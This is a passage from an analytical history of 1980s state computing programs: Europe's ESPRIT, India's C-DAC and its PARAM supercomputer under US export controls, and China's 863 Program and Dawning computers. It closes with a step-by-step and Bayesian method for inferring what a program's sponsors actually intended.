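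The Commission began to emphasize cooperation when describing ESPRIT's goals. Erik Arnold and Ken Guy argued that cooperation had replaced technology as the main objective. Sandholtz only partly agreed, since the order of the goals varied between documents and it was too early to measure technology gaps. The 1985 review listed cooperation first. According to the European Commission's *Esprit. The first phase* (1987), the Council then asked for a further report on the projects' economic impact, and the Commission answered with a long list of technical results. The order of the goals seems to have depended on who was asking, so it is weak evidence of what the Commission wanted. The Council's request is clearer evidence that the governments still expected an industrial return.

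The fight over the second phase shows the Commission's priorities better. In 1986 the Commission wanted to start this phase two years early because the money was running out. A senior official told Sandholtz that it could have submitted ESPRIT to the Council separately, but instead included it in the new framework program, the Community's plan for all its research, expecting this to help win approval for smaller programs that governments might otherwise reject. Britain and Germany resisted the size of the whole package, which the Council eventually cut from 10.3 to 5.2 billion ECU, with a little more held in reserve. Almost nobody objected to ESPRIT, but it was held up for more than a year. The heads of the twelve companies warned that they would have to release or reassign 600 researchers.

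The Commission had therefore risked its most popular industrial program to widen its role in research, though it probably did not expect such a long delay. A sponsor that cared only about the computer industry would have had no reason to take that risk.

The second phase also spread the work more widely. Its aims now included the Community's "economic and social cohesion", which meant narrowing the gap between richer and poorer regions. By Sandholtz's counts, Greek organizations took part in about 10 percent of first-phase projects and 28 percent of the initial second-phase projects, while British participation rose only from 70 to 76 percent. Projects had more partners by then, which explains some of the increase, and governments could use their committee to bargain over who joined. A small country's main purpose may have been to get a share of the work.

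In the early 1990s another independent board, with members from Fiat, IBM and Daimler-Benz, recommended ending ESPRIT and replacing it with new research. Martin Bangemann, the commissioner responsible, replied that plans for the fourth framework program had largely incorporated the recommendations (CORDIS, *Commission reply to criticism of ESPRIT, RACE and DRIVE*). ESPRIT continued within that program, with more attention to what users needed. CORDIS's *Director-General for Industry discusses the specific programme on information technologies* describes the objective as helping European industry "stay at the forefront", although ESPRIT had begun because European industry was behind.

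The companies had meanwhile changed their minds about public money. In 1994 Bangemann convened a group on the information society that included Davignon and six representatives of the original twelve. The group recommended relying on markets and said its approach did not mean more subsidies. The framework programs kept growing anyway. The current one has 94.1 billion euros for 2021 to 2027, and according to Science|Business' *Inventing Europe* (2024), the EU is planning the next for 2028 to 2034. The framework programs cover far more than computing, and many universities and governments now have their own reasons to keep them, so their survival doesn't prove that anyone planned it in 1982. But the Commission's role in research did outlast the demands of the companies that had helped to create it.

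### Evidence that would separate the two readings

Most of the record fits both readings, that Davignon wanted strong companies and that he wanted a role for Brussels, because he also saw cooperation as the way to fix the industry's weakness. He told the twelve companies that separate national programs would repeat the same work many times. An official with either aim would have required partners from two countries.

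The two aims called for different responses when companies could cooperate without the Commission. Early in 1984 there were rumors that the large companies, tired of waiting for the Council, might set up their own program. In 1985 France launched EUREKA, a scheme for cross-border industrial research funded by national governments, with a secretariat of seven people outside the Community's institutions. If the Commission mainly wanted stronger companies, its officials should have welcomed both schemes, but if it mainly wanted a place in research policy, they should have seen both as threats, whatever they said in public. Their internal papers on the two schemes would be better evidence of the Commission's main aim than another survey of participants.

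The files on individual projects would help too. Participants complained that officials merged proposals, which caused serious problems, and the Pannenborg board thought six partners was the practical limit. It also said the Commission should have stopped unproductive projects more often. If officials mostly merged proposals to bring in another country, and protected weak projects that included many countries, they were putting the network ahead of the technology. If they merged proposals to combine complementary skills or stretch a limited budget, the industrial reading would be more plausible.

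The available evidence suggests that the Commission's priorities changed. The memo about MITI and the questions about market share date from Davignon's time, while the decision to tie ESPRIT to the framework program came after he left. His team probably wanted stronger companies and used cooperation to get them. By 1987 the Commission seems to have valued ESPRIT at least as much for the research policy it could support as for strengthening companies.

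## India and China: computing programs under export controls

Indian and Chinese laboratories, unlike the companies in ESPRIT, could not buy every American computer they could afford. The United States used export controls, which restrict the sale of a technology to certain foreign buyers, to keep its fastest machines from countries that might design weapons with them. China also faced the rules of CoCom, a committee through which the United States and its allies limited sales to communist states. Both governments started programs to build their own computers. Outsiders have less reason to doubt a state that says it wants to build a machine if it has tried and failed to buy one, though how much less depends on what India and China had failed to get.

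### India's attempt to buy a Cray

In the mid-1980s India wanted at least two American supercomputers to forecast the monsoon. According to *Planned sale of US computer to India points up snags in relations* (The Christian Science Monitor, December 1986), a supercomputer could produce a ten-day forecast in five hours, while slower computers took more than 150 hours, over half of the forecast period. But a supercomputer could also help design nuclear weapons and break codes. India had exploded a nuclear device in 1974 and bought most of its arms from the Soviet Union, and its rival Pakistan was an American ally.

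American officials at first wanted Americans to operate the machine and make surprise inspections. India refused, saying this infringed its sovereignty. After a year of deadlock, the two sides reached a tentative agreement, apparently without those conditions, but still had to settle on a model. N. Seshagiri, who headed computer development for the Indian government, said India would not pull older technology out of the American "garbage pit".

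Eleven months later India had settled for less than it wanted. A minister, K. Natwar Singh, told the upper house of parliament that the United States would release the Cray X-MP/14 but not the larger X-MP/24, according to the Rajya Sabha's *Purchase of Cray XMP-14 Super Computer from U. S. A* (1987). He said the smaller model met India's needs and had the same processors as the larger one. He was answering a member who had asked why India was buying an inferior machine, so he had little choice but to defend the purchase. The computer went to the National Centre for Medium Range Weather Forecasting (NCMRWF), which dedicated it to the nation on 25 March 1989.

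The United States refused to sell India the larger Cray model, delayed the sale of the smaller one, and attached conditions to its use. India Environment Portal's *Fray over Cray* reports that the weather center's Cray stayed under direct American security until 1994. *Supercomputing in India*, a set of slides from C-DAC, the agency that built India's own supercomputer, gives a simpler account in which the United States denies the sale and India responds by founding C-DAC.

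*Cray Deal a Casualty of Atomic Weapon Fears* (Auerbach, 1993) cites a May 1992 Times of India report about scientists who wanted to use the Cray for "urgent calculations" on a combat aircraft and surface-to-surface missiles. The American rules kept them out, and Cray's managers took this as proof that the safeguards worked. The episode also shows that Indian officials had uses for such a machine besides monsoon forecasting, though forecasting was a sincere purpose of the weather center.

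### One gigaflop in three years

In the mid-1990s, L. M. Patnaik, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, described the Indian program's origins in *High Performance Computing in India and Far-East*. By this account, the government decided in 1987 to build a supercomputer, partly because of delays in getting a Cray and partly because it believed Indian engineers could do it. In August 1988 it set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) with 375 million rupees for three years. C-DAC was to deliver a machine that ran at 1,000 megaflops, or a billion arithmetic operations a second, by 1991. None of the other sponsors in the 1980s had committed itself to a set of promises so short and so easy to check.

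C-DAC's engineers connected up to 256 ordinary processors instead of copying the Cray, which relied on a very fast, specially designed one. They chose the transputer, a chip with built-in links to neighboring chips, made by Inmos, the British company that had a seat on the Alvey committee. C-DAC showed a 64-processor prototype in Zurich in 1990 and delivered the PARAM 8000 the following summer. Patnaik wrote that "only the chips were imported".

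Accounts of the result differ slightly. The table compares the plan with figures from Patnaik, C-DAC's slides, Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993), and a C-DAC advertising feature in the magazine Frontline.

| | Plan of 1988 | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 1991 | July 1991 (C-DAC) or August 1991 (Patnaik) |
| Speed | 1,000 megaflops at peak | About 1,000 at peak, 100 to 200 in real use (Patnaik) |
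| Money | 375 million rupees (Patnaik) or 320 million (Frontline) | 370 million rupees (Down To Earth) |
| Work | Not stated | 300 person-years (all but Frontline) |
| Uses | Applications "of national importance" (C-DAC) | More than 40 demonstration programs (Patnaik) |

The PARAM 8000 met its speed target as written, because C-DAC's slides give the target as peak speed, which is the combined speed of the processors if none of them ever waited for data. Each of its 256 transputers had a peak of 4.25 megaflops, for a total of 1,088, but on real problems the machine reached 10 to 20 percent of that. Another state agency, C-DOT, which developed telephone exchanges, had signed a contract in February 1988 for a parallel computer with a peak of 640 megaflops and set itself a target of 200 in actual use, so Indian officials knew how to write a target closer to what users needed. Nuclear scientists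 in Bombay also estimated that they needed 200 megaflops in actual use, which the PARAM 8000 reached only at its best.

Accounts also differ on the size of the machine delivered in 1991. Patnaik, who wrote only a few years later, says clearly that it had 256 processors, but some accounts give it only 64, like the Zurich prototype. If those accounts are right, its peak was about 270 megaflops, and by the deadline C-DAC had designed a gigaflop computer but not delivered one.

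Auerbach wrote that India spent $10 million developing its supercomputer, the price of one Cray, and Patnaik converted the budget to $12 million. Both figures seem to use the mid-1990s exchange rate of about 31 rupees to the dollar. In 1988 a dollar bought about 14 rupees, so the original budget was worth roughly $27 million. That money paid for a research center and a working design, but it was more than the price of one Cray.

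### Insurance, independence or pride

A government that fears losing access to foreign computers may pay for a domestic one as insurance, even if it is slower or costs more. That motive would explain why India founded C-DAC, but so would a wish for technical independence or a wish to replace one computer it could not buy. The three motives would have led India to act differently once it could buy from abroad again.

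India kept C-DAC open after the X-MP/14 arrived in 1989, which suggests that it wanted more than a replacement for the missing Cray. It also kept trying to buy Crays, which suggests that independence was not its overriding aim. While C-DAC was building PARAM, the Indian Institute of Science ordered a second Cray for $10 million. Cray built the machine in about 1990, but the American government argued for two years about safeguards, and India gave up in December 1992. By then it had PARAM and could do without the Cray. This is what we would expect if C-DAC was insurance against export controls, although the institute that wanted the Cray and the officials who funded C-DAC may simply have had different aims.

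Other Indian laboratories also developed parallel computers, as if they needed insurance of their own. The National Aerospace Laboratory had a small one running in 1986, two years before C-DAC existed, because its old mainframe could not handle its airflow problems. A defense research group started work on another in August 1988. The nuclear scientists in Bombay talked to C-DAC about a machine and then built one themselves in 1992, citing the "vulnerability" of their program. If the state had founded C-DAC mainly to serve its weapons laboratories, those laboratories would have had less reason to duplicate its work.

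C-DAC's own managers wanted customers and recognition. By early 1993 PARAM had 14 buyers, who paid about $350,000 each and included universities in Canada, Britain and Germany and two Russian research institutes. Vijay Bhatkar, C-DAC's director, told Outlook India that great nations are not built on borrowed technology. For its second mission C-DAC aimed at a thousandfold increase, to a teraflop, by 1998. Patnaik noted with pride that nobody outside the United States, Europe and Japan was in that race. Down To Earth's *Giga hit or mega flop?* (1998) put that year's PARAM 10000 at 100 gigaflops, a tenth of the goal. C-DAC could answer that it had promised a design that would scale to a teraflop. Still, the second target was more ambitious than the first, came when denial was less of a threat, and looks more like a matter of pride.

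When C-DAC found early in 1992 that the PARAM 8000 was too weak, it added Intel's i860 processor. The dispute over the second Cray was still going on in Washington. C-DAC put speed first, where a sponsor set on independence from the United States would have hesitated to use an American processor. It kept the same programming tools so that its users could move their work to the new machine.

### The letter to Deng Xiaoping

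The Chinese program started with a much wider purpose. On 3 March 1986 four senior scientists, Wang Daheng, Wang Ganchang, Yang Jiachi and Chen Fangyun, wrote to Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader, urging a national effort in advanced technology. Deng replied two days later that the government must decide without delay. This led to the 863 Program, named after the year and month of the letter. The Ministry of Science and Technology's *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)* credits Deng's "strategic vision and resolution".

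The official account leaves out Premier Zhao Ziyang. *The Futurists of Beijing* (Gewirtz, 2019) shows that Deng's note told Zhao to take charge, but many later versions cut that sentence. Zhao lost power in 1989, and the party removed him from its history. He had spent three years preparing a response to what he called the New Technological Revolution, an idea he drew partly from the American writer Alvin Toffler. He hoped that a poor country could skip some stages of industrial growth by going straight to new technologies.

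Zhao told the program's scientists in April 1986 that advanced technology was "not an end in itself" and had to serve the economy. He said nobody could yet know which technologies would do that best, whereas in the Mao years everyone could concentrate on the bomb and the missile. The four scientists had themselves asked for a program that combined military and civilian work and put civilian interests first.

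Other scholars have treated the 863 Program as mainly military, but Gewirtz's civilian reading seems better for computing. The military reading has some support, since the defense science commission helped run the program and Zhao opened his first planning meeting with space weapons. But he discussed the weapons as a source of people and equipment for wider uses, and nearly a third of the program's money went to biotechnology and about a quarter to information technology. The armed forces also already had a supercomputer. *The Development and Innovation of the First Supercomputer YH-1 in China* (Si and Feng, 2021) describes the machine, which the National University of Defense Technology finished in 1983 and which could do 100 million calculations a second. However, the 863 Program's planned budget of 10 billion yuan was large enough to serve several aims.

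### From the intelligent computer to the server

The program's planners chose "intelligent computers" as theme 306, modeling it on Japan's Fifth Generation project, which was then halfway through its planned duration. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book about that project had come out in Chinese in 1985.

In March 1990 the government set up the National Research Center for Intelligent Computing Systems inside the Chinese Academy of Sciences. *曙光高性能计算机的创新历程与启示* (Fu 2009), a history of the Dawning computers that the center later built, gives the fullest account of what happened next. The center's director, Li Guojie, debated what to build with Ji Fusheng, the chief engineer of the science commission's high-technology department; Wang Chengwei of the theme's expert group; and others. They decided against an intelligent machine because the computer industry had settled on international standards,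 and they thought a special Prolog computer outside those standards had no great future. Instead, they would build a general-purpose parallel computer and run intelligent software on it.

For their first product they chose a server in which several standard microprocessors share one memory. Fu gives four reasons:

- Such a server offered more speed for the money than minicomputers or mainframes.
- Foreign companies had not yet perfected parallel machines, and none had a monopoly.
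- The hard part was software, which suited China's strengths better than hardware did.
- Once the center had mastered the first machine, it could develop a whole series.

Only the second reason has much to do with foreign control of supply. A company starting a product line might give the others.

Li's part in the decision makes it more credible. His own research was on intelligent search, close to the Fifth Generation's subject, so he argued against the value of his own expertise. But he also gained from the new course as head of the Dawning project. Fu relied partly on an interview with him and on material from his institute, and quotes no supporter of the intelligent machine.

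The center sent five engineers to Silicon Valley, where they could get parts and tools quickly. They returned in February 1993 after eleven months, so they must have left around March 1992, three months before Japan presented its final results. The Chinese experts therefore drew their conclusion from the rise of standard microprocessors, which MITI's officials could also see, without waiting for the Japanese project to disappoint.

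The decision was also cheap. Dawning One cost the 863 Program 2 million yuan in 1992, a tiny part of the planned 10 billion. The center benefited from coming late to the mistaken fashion for reasoning machines. It was two years old and had no half-built machine to write off, and Fu mentions no promise to a finance ministry like MITI's promise of 1,000 processors.

Dawning One, built around Motorola's 88100 processor, appeared in 1993. NCIC still had its original purpose, intelligent computing, in its name. But in the 1990s its web page, *National Research Center for Intelligent Computing*, listed "marketable" parallel computers among its key projects and assigned intelligent systems to basic research. This fits Perrow's distinction between an organization's official goals, here reflected in the center's name, and its operative goals, reflected in its project list.

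The new machine was meant for use, but few people used it at first because the engineers had altered its Unix operating system and programs bought abroad would not run on it. Li later ruled that nobody could change a line of the operating system on each processor node, which by then came from IBM. After a second machine, the Dawning 1000 of 1995, the center also stopped trying to match the world's fastest computers and concentrated on servers that could handle business data and networks as well as scientific work.

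### Goals kept and goals dropped

The Indian record is harder to interpret than it first seems, because the program's success hides what its sponsor would have given up. The sponsor set a performance target and a deadline, and the engineers met both, at least by the measure they had chosen. As long as C-DAC could reach a gigaflop with imported chips, within budget and on time, it never had to choose between speed, low cost and independence.

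China's planners had to choose between building a reasoning machine, as the theme called for, and serving the economy by building something that people would buy. They gave up the reasoning machine. This is good evidence that the people who ran the theme ranked a useful domestic computer above machine intelligence. It is weaker evidence about the state as a whole, because a few experts made the decision and spent very little money on it. The experts may also have cared about machine intelligence as much as ever and thought that ordinary computers were the quicker way to it.

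### What denial reveals about a goal

A state that can buy the best computers may still build its own to support its companies, employ its engineers or impress its neighbors, so its announced need for a machine is only one explanation among several. Export controls give a state a reason to build even if it has none of those aims, which makes its announced need a more likely explanation. The Indian and Chinese programs both support this to some degree. India set out to get a fast computer soon, and C-DAC took the quickest route to one.

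But both countries did get some American machines. Around 1990 China's main oil-prospecting company imported a high-performance computer on condition that it be used only to look for oil. According to Fu, American engineers held the key to the glass-walled room where it stood and could see all the data. Song Jian, the head of the science commission, called the glass house a disgrace to China. India's Cray was supervised in a similar way. Lisa Kjaer, who dealt with trade policy for Cray, thought the company had lost the second sale because India was angry at giving up control over how its machine was used.

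India and China both lacked a computer that they could use for any purpose without a supplier's permission. Denial makes a state's claim to need such a machine more believable, but it also makes the machine's purpose harder to infer, because freedom from supervision is most valuable for the uses that the supplier forbids. Gary Milhollin, who campaigned against the sales from a research group in Washington, said that India's need to build its own machine vindicated the American policy. He assumed that weapons were the most important use, but the record of who used PARAM, the Indian machine, does not settle that.

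It is difficult to tell whether a state built computers for prestige or as insurance against export controls, because a refusal to sell is also an insult. Chinese officials compared Dawning One to a satellite launch, and Wang Daheng, one of the four who had written to Deng, ranked such computers with the nuclear bomb. Science and Technology Daily (2014) claims that CoCom lifted its ban on selling China billion-operation computers three days after Dawning One appeared. Fu tells almost the same story about the Dawning 1000, which appeared two years later, but has the United States lifting the ban. The story is probably a legend, since it is told about two different machines, but it is revealing because it presents domestic computers as a way to gain access to foreign ones.

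The behavior of foreign sellers gives that idea some support. Ji Fusheng said that foreign companies changed their strategies when Dawning bid for contracts, and that buyers saved more than the state had spent on Dawning. Outlook India reported that Cray was cutting its prices to win back Indian customers. Neither source is neutral, since Ji had supported the project and Outlook was writing a flattering profile. If they were right, a domestic machine could pay for itself even while most buyers still preferred the foreign one.

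In India, many users who wanted the best available computer bought it when they could. The weather center that had waited for the first Cray later bought another, one of a pair with a combined speed of more than six petaflops, according to R&D World's *India's Ministry of Earth Sciences Deploys New Cray XC40 Supercomputers*. The Indian Institute of Science, which never received its machine in 1992, installed a Cray with Intel and Nvidia chips. The state kept C-DAC in reserve as a domestic supplier, and C-DAC went on building PARAM computers.

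China's builders also relied on foreign parts for years, but American controls on China lasted, and the domestic effort shifted from complete machines to the chips inside them. By 2009 Dawning planned to use the Chinese Loongson processor in its next supercomputer. Reed, Gannon and Dongarra (2022) conclude in *Reinventing High Performance Computing* that the controls only strengthened China's determination to invent its own technology. In the early 1990s the restrictions covered finished computers, and both countries got around them by wiring together chips that anyone could buy. Today's controls apply to the chips themselves. In April 2026 Dawning's successor company, Sugon, unveiled a cluster of 60,000 Chinese-made AI accelerators, which Lin presented in *863计划40年* as the outcome of forty years of the 863 Program.

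## A procedure for inferring a program's objectives

Most of the six sponsors eventually had to choose between their stated goals. What they protected then is usually better evidence of their aims than the original announcement. The table compares the announcements with the choices. The last column gives the operative goal that the record supports best and the body that held it. Every entry in that column is a judgment, and the Japanese one is the least certain.

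| Program | Announced goal | Who paid | What the sponsor defended under pressure | What survived | Best-supported operative goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: Fifth Generation | Computers that reason from stored knowledge, and leadership in research | MITI alone, after the companies refused to pay half | A large special-purpose parallel machine | A successor program with the same form and a new subject | MITI: its own mission, or prestige from original research |
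| United States: Strategic Computing | Machine intelligence for military uses | DARPA | Chips, parallel computers and, after 1989, AI research | Parallel computing, within a new federal program | DARPA's computing office: building up the research base |
| Britain: Alvey | A better competitive position in world markets | The state, with companies expected to pay half of their own costs | The 50 percent limit and the end date | Networks between companies and universities, and a much smaller successor | The directorate and its companies: support for domestic industry |
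| European Community: ESPRIT | Technological parity and about 30 percent of the world market | The Community and the participants, half each | Cross-border cooperation, and a place in the wider research budget | The framework programs | The Commission: support for industry at first, later its own role in research |
| India: C-DAC | A billion-operation supercomputer by 1991 | The central government | Speed, even if it meant adding American processors | C-DAC and its PARAM computers | The government: insurance against denied supply |
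| China: 863 Program, theme 306 | Intelligent computers | The state | A general-purpose computer that people would buy | The Dawning computers | The theme's experts: support for domestic industry |

A lead over a foreign rival does not appear in the last column, although sponsors in Tokyo, Washington, London and Brussels all cited foreign competition when they asked for money. States do sometimes pursue such a lead. MITI's New Series project of the 1970s aimed to match a particular range of IBM computers, and the companies paid about half the cost.

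### Five goals that recur

Five operative goals explain most of what the sponsors did. Each leads to different behavior, so an analyst can look for evidence that fits one goal better than another.

- A lead over a rival. The sponsor wants its country ahead of a particular competitor, in a market or in weapons. It will spend on something like the rival's scale, keep valuable results at home and drop a technology that falls behind.
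- Support for domestic industry. The sponsor wants its companies to be stronger, whether or not they overtake anyone. It will let them choose much of the work, ask them to share the cost, and accept projects close to what they already sell.
- The sponsor's own budget and mission. A ministry or agency wants to keep its role. It will have a successor ready before the program ends, and will protect whatever it promised to the people who approve its money.
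- Prestige or institution building. The sponsor wants foreign respect for its country's research, or laboratories and research communities that outlast the program. Both depend on good work that others can see, so such a sponsor will publish results and look after its researchers, and will care less about who sells the products.
- Insurance against denied supply. The sponsor wants a domestic source in case foreigners refuse to sell. It will keep that source going even when it can import something better.

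One sponsor can have several of these goals, and different bodies within a state often do. The announced goal should also stay on the list. India's weather center did want to forecast the monsoon, and Cooper seems to have wanted the military systems he promised Congress.

### Signals that a sponsor could fake

An actor can easily announce a goal, whether or not it intends to pursue it. In a 1970 book on diplomacy, the American political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals, which an actor can send "on the cheap", from indices, which are hard to fake because they require too much of the actor or are too much a part of what it is (Snyder 2000, *Robert Jervis*). MITI officials' talk of contributing to world science was a signal. The staff they recruited and the budgets they fought for each year come closer to being indices.

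*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways leaders can make a message credible by making it costly. They can sink costs by paying for something in advance, such as mobilizing troops, or tie their hands by making a commitment that people at home will punish them for breaking. Research programs involve versions of both. MITI sank costs when it went ahead without the companies' money, and tied its hands when it promised a machine with 1,000 processors. It renewed that promise when it approved the final stage, for which Tech Monitor reported it would put up about $240 million between 1989 and 1992.

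Expense alone is weak evidence of purpose, since the project would have cost MITI the same whether it wanted prestige or a continuing mission. An act helps to distinguish two goals only if a sponsor with one goal would lose much more by it than a sponsor with the other. Publishing results meets this test, because a ministry that wants the respect of foreign scientists loses little by publishing, while one that wants to surprise foreign companies loses a great deal. Promises are harder to interpret. Once MITI had committed itself to the big machine, it had a reason to keep building it whatever its original purpose, so its persistence is weaker evidence of that purpose than it seems.

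Analysts also tend to stop at the first explanation that fits. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, designed a method to prevent this and described it in *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of the CIA's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). The analyst writes the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then takes one item of evidence at a time and judges how well it fits each hypothesis. An item that fits all of them has no diagnostic value. Heuer compares it to a fever, which shows that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has. Because analysts can find support for almost any reasonable hypothesis, Heuer favors the one with the least evidence against it.

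Dhami and colleagues (2019) list Heuer's method among the techniques intelligence agencies adopted to counter confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that supports what one already believes. Heuer did not promise correct answers, because the method still depends on fallible judgments about incomplete information.

Officials rarely judge foreign intentions in such an orderly way. Yarhi-Milo (2013), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on American views of the Soviet Union under Presidents Carter and Reagan and British views of Nazi Germany. Leaders' expectations largely determined what they noticed. Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, kept believing that the Soviet Union was expansionist even when Mikhail Gorbachev made sacrifices to reassure the West. Neville Chamberlain relied on his personal impressions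 of Hitler. Leaders gave more weight to vivid information than to figures, while intelligence agencies inferred intentions from weapons counts. Yarhi-Milo did not assess whether the observers were right, so her study explains how people reach such judgments but not which method works best.

The American reaction to Japan fits her findings. Feigenbaum and McCorduck's vivid book alarmed Congress, but the budget figures were much less alarming. ICOT received 470 million yen, about $2 million, in its first year, according to *Progress on the project* (Ahl, 1984), an interview with Fuchi.

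A policy brief from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, applies the idea of credible signals to AI. It notes that companies lead much of the innovation and may have different motives from the state where they are based. An observer of an AI program therefore has to ask who sent a signal as well as what the sender gave up to send it.

### The procedure, step by step

1. List the rival goals before weighing any evidence, and name the body that might have held each one. Include the announced goal and the possibility that nobody had a settled purpose. Heuer recommends doing this in a group with varied backgrounds, because people are poor at thinking of all the possibilities alone. He also warns against discarding a hypothesis because nobody has found evidence for it yet.

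2. Compare successive drafts of the plan and see what stays the same. At DARPA the three research fields remained while the enemy changed from Japan to the Soviet Union. In Britain the balance between fields changed when companies took over the drafting, which is a good sign of their influence. Something that survives a change of author is stronger evidence than something that one author kept repeating.

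3. Separate new money from relabeled money. If a state would have spent the money anyway, the spending is no evidence of a new goal. The Commission won approval for ESPRIT partly by assuring governments that it would fit within existing research budgets, and much of DARPA's first-year money went to fields where work was already under way. Relabeling can also show what a sponsor wants to keep, as when DARPA moved its parallel computers into a program with a different announced purpose. An announced total may even include money that nobody has committed. An excerpt from Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book in Creative Computing (1984) put the Japanese government's planned contribution at about $450 million and said it expected industry to match that or perhaps double it. This implied a program of at least $900 million, but the companies contributed no money.

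4. See who pays and who refuses. Companies know their own markets, so they are good judges of whether a project will help them sell anything. Official descriptions of who is paying can mislead. In the summary that Kahaner relays, an official of JIPDEC, the project's planning secretariat, wrote that the government had set up ICOT "through joint investment with private enterprise", while Furukawa wrote that MITI had covered every year's budget. Contributions in kind also matter. Ahl reported that the companies were supporting ICOT with the part-time services of about 100 people, so they were not wholly indifferent to it.

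5. Watch what the sponsor does when the technology changes. Standard microprocessors overtook special AI hardware during the 1980s. DARPA moved to ordinary workstations and China's experts dropped the reasoning machine, but MITI kept its special hardware. A change in technology reveals a goal only if it forces the sponsor to give something up, which C-DAC never had to do in its first three years.

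6. Check the sponsor's other programs. If a ministry runs a separate program that suits a goal much better, that goal becomes a poor explanation for the first one. MITI's supercomputer project counts against the market-lead reading of the Fifth Generation in this way, and the Indian nuclear scientists' own parallel computer counts against the idea that the state founded C-DAC mainly for them.

7. Ask who gains from a threatening reading, and who gains from a reassuring one. Feigenbaum and Cooper both stood to gain from American fear of Japan, and Nakamura and Shibuya first published their reassuring account through MITI's own research institute. A threatening reading has an advantage even when nobody profits from it. According to Snyder, Jervis found that people tend to overestimate how far opponents intend the harmful effects of their actions. The consequences can also be large. Garvey (2020),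 in *"AI for Social Good" and the First AI Arms Race*, argues that Japan's announcement set off a race that lasted more than a decade.

The analyst can then put the evidence in Heuer's table, remove any item that fits every possible goal and check which few items the conclusion depends on. Heuer's last step is to write down what future events would change the conclusion. In 1982 an analyst could have written that a ministry seeking a market lead would restrict access to its results as the machine neared completion. But when MITI approved the final stage, it offered Japanese and foreign companies free access to the patents and copyrights, Tech Monitor reported. MITI made the offer to attract foreign participants, so it wanted something in return.

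### The Japanese case in numbers

An analyst can put rough numbers on such a table using Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a goal after new evidence:

P(goal | evidence) = P(goal) × P(evidence | goal) ÷ P(evidence)

The prior, P(goal), is how probable the goal seemed beforehand. The likelihood, P(evidence | goal), is how probable the evidence would be if the sponsor had that goal. P(evidence) is the sum, over all the goals, of prior times likelihood. The posterior, P(goal | evidence), is a goal's prior times its likelihood, divided by P(evidence). The likelihood ratio is the likelihood under one goal divided by the likelihood under another. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence, like Heuer's fever, is no more probable under one than the other, so it can't help distinguish them.

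The numbers below are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often a ministry that wants prestige publishes its research, and other values would also be reasonable. The calculation covers three possible goals for MITI: overtaking the American computer industry in the market by the 1990s, winning prestige through original research, and preserving the ministry's own mission. The first starts with a probability of 0.5, because many people in the early 1980s believed it was MITI's goal and MITI had built earlier consortia to match IBM. The other two start at 0.25 each.

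First, the companies refused to pay. If MITI had wanted to win markets soon, it would probably have designed a project they were willing to pay for, as it had with the VLSI project. A ministry that mainly wanted a mission could go ahead with almost any subject. Second, MITI made the results open, which would be unlikely if it planned to surprise its rivals and very likely if it wanted recognition. Third, MITI kept its special hardware, which seems most probable if it was protecting a promise to the Ministry of Finance and less probable if it cared mainly about sales or science.

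| | Market lead | Prestige | Ministry's mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Likelihood: companies refuse to pay | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Probability after this observation | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Likelihood: open results | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Probability after this observation | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.44 |
| Likelihood: special hardware kept | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Probability after this observation | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.61 |

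For the companies' refusal, the products of prior and likelihood are 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, which add up to 0.45. Dividing each product by 0.45 gives the first set of probabilities, which become the priors for the next observation.

The probability of the market-lead reading falls from 50 percent to about 5 percent, and it stays low when the assumptions change. Someone who began 80 percent sure of it, with the rest split evenly among the other readings, would end about 18 percent sure. To end at even odds, they would have to begin about 95 percent sure.

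The ranking of prestige and mission is much less stable. Prestige is slightly ahead, 0.49 to 0.44, until the hardware observation is included, which puts mission well ahead. The ranking therefore depends on the judgment that a ministry seeking prestige would be only half as likely to keep the special machines as one pursuing a mission. But Fuchi and his colleagues believed in those machines, and a ministry that wanted to support original research might well have deferred to them. If the likelihood under prestige is above about 0.71 instead of 0.4, prestige is ahead again. MITI could also have wanted both, which would make the ranking less important.

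How far the probability of the first reading falls depends on how narrowly one defines it. A ministry that wanted Japan to lead computer research in the long run, and expected sales much later, would not have been surprised when the companies declined to pay, and might also have published its early results. If both observations have a likelihood of 0.6 under this broader reading, its final probability is 0.32, close to prestige at 0.24 and mission at 0.43. The evidence counts heavily against a plan to take the American market by the 1990s, but much less against the long-run ambition that the planners stated openly in 1981.

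### What an observer could have seen in 1983

The calculation uses facts that became clear over a decade, so it is a poor guide to how the procedure would have worked at the time. A fairer test uses only what an American analyst could have known at the end of 1983.

The analyst might have started with *Supercomputers*, an Intelligence Community Staff memorandum of 26 January 1983. A White House committee had met two days earlier, and its members' opinions had "differed dramatically". The staff member who wrote the memorandum saw no strong commitment in the government to respond to Japan. He or she asked intelligence agencies what computers they used and planned to buy, how a successful Japanese machine would affect them, and how likely the Japanese were to succeed. None of the memorandum's seven questions was about what Japan wanted. Yarhi-Milo found a similar habit in intelligence agencies,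 which concentrated on what a rival could do.

According to the attached charts, from Los Alamos National Laboratory, MITI and Japan's computer industry wanted to lead in supercomputing. The charts listed three national projects, for components, a high-speed computer and the Fifth Generation. One chart covered the high-speed project separately, listing $200 million for 1982 to 1989 and six participating companies that were also lending staff to ICOT. An analyst could therefore have checked MITI's other programs using this document alone. But another chart, based on a magazine article, described the Fifth Generation as having a processor capable of up to 100 billion arithmetic operations a second, which made it look like a supercomputer project too.

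Ehud Shapiro, an Israeli computer scientist who worked on logic programming, described his visit to ICOT in *The fifth generation project* (1983). He presented the program as part of Japan's effort to lead the computer industry. He also wrote that the project would do original research and share its results, to refute the charge that Japan used foreign knowledge without contributing any of its own. His account supports both the prestige reading and the long-run version of the lead reading.

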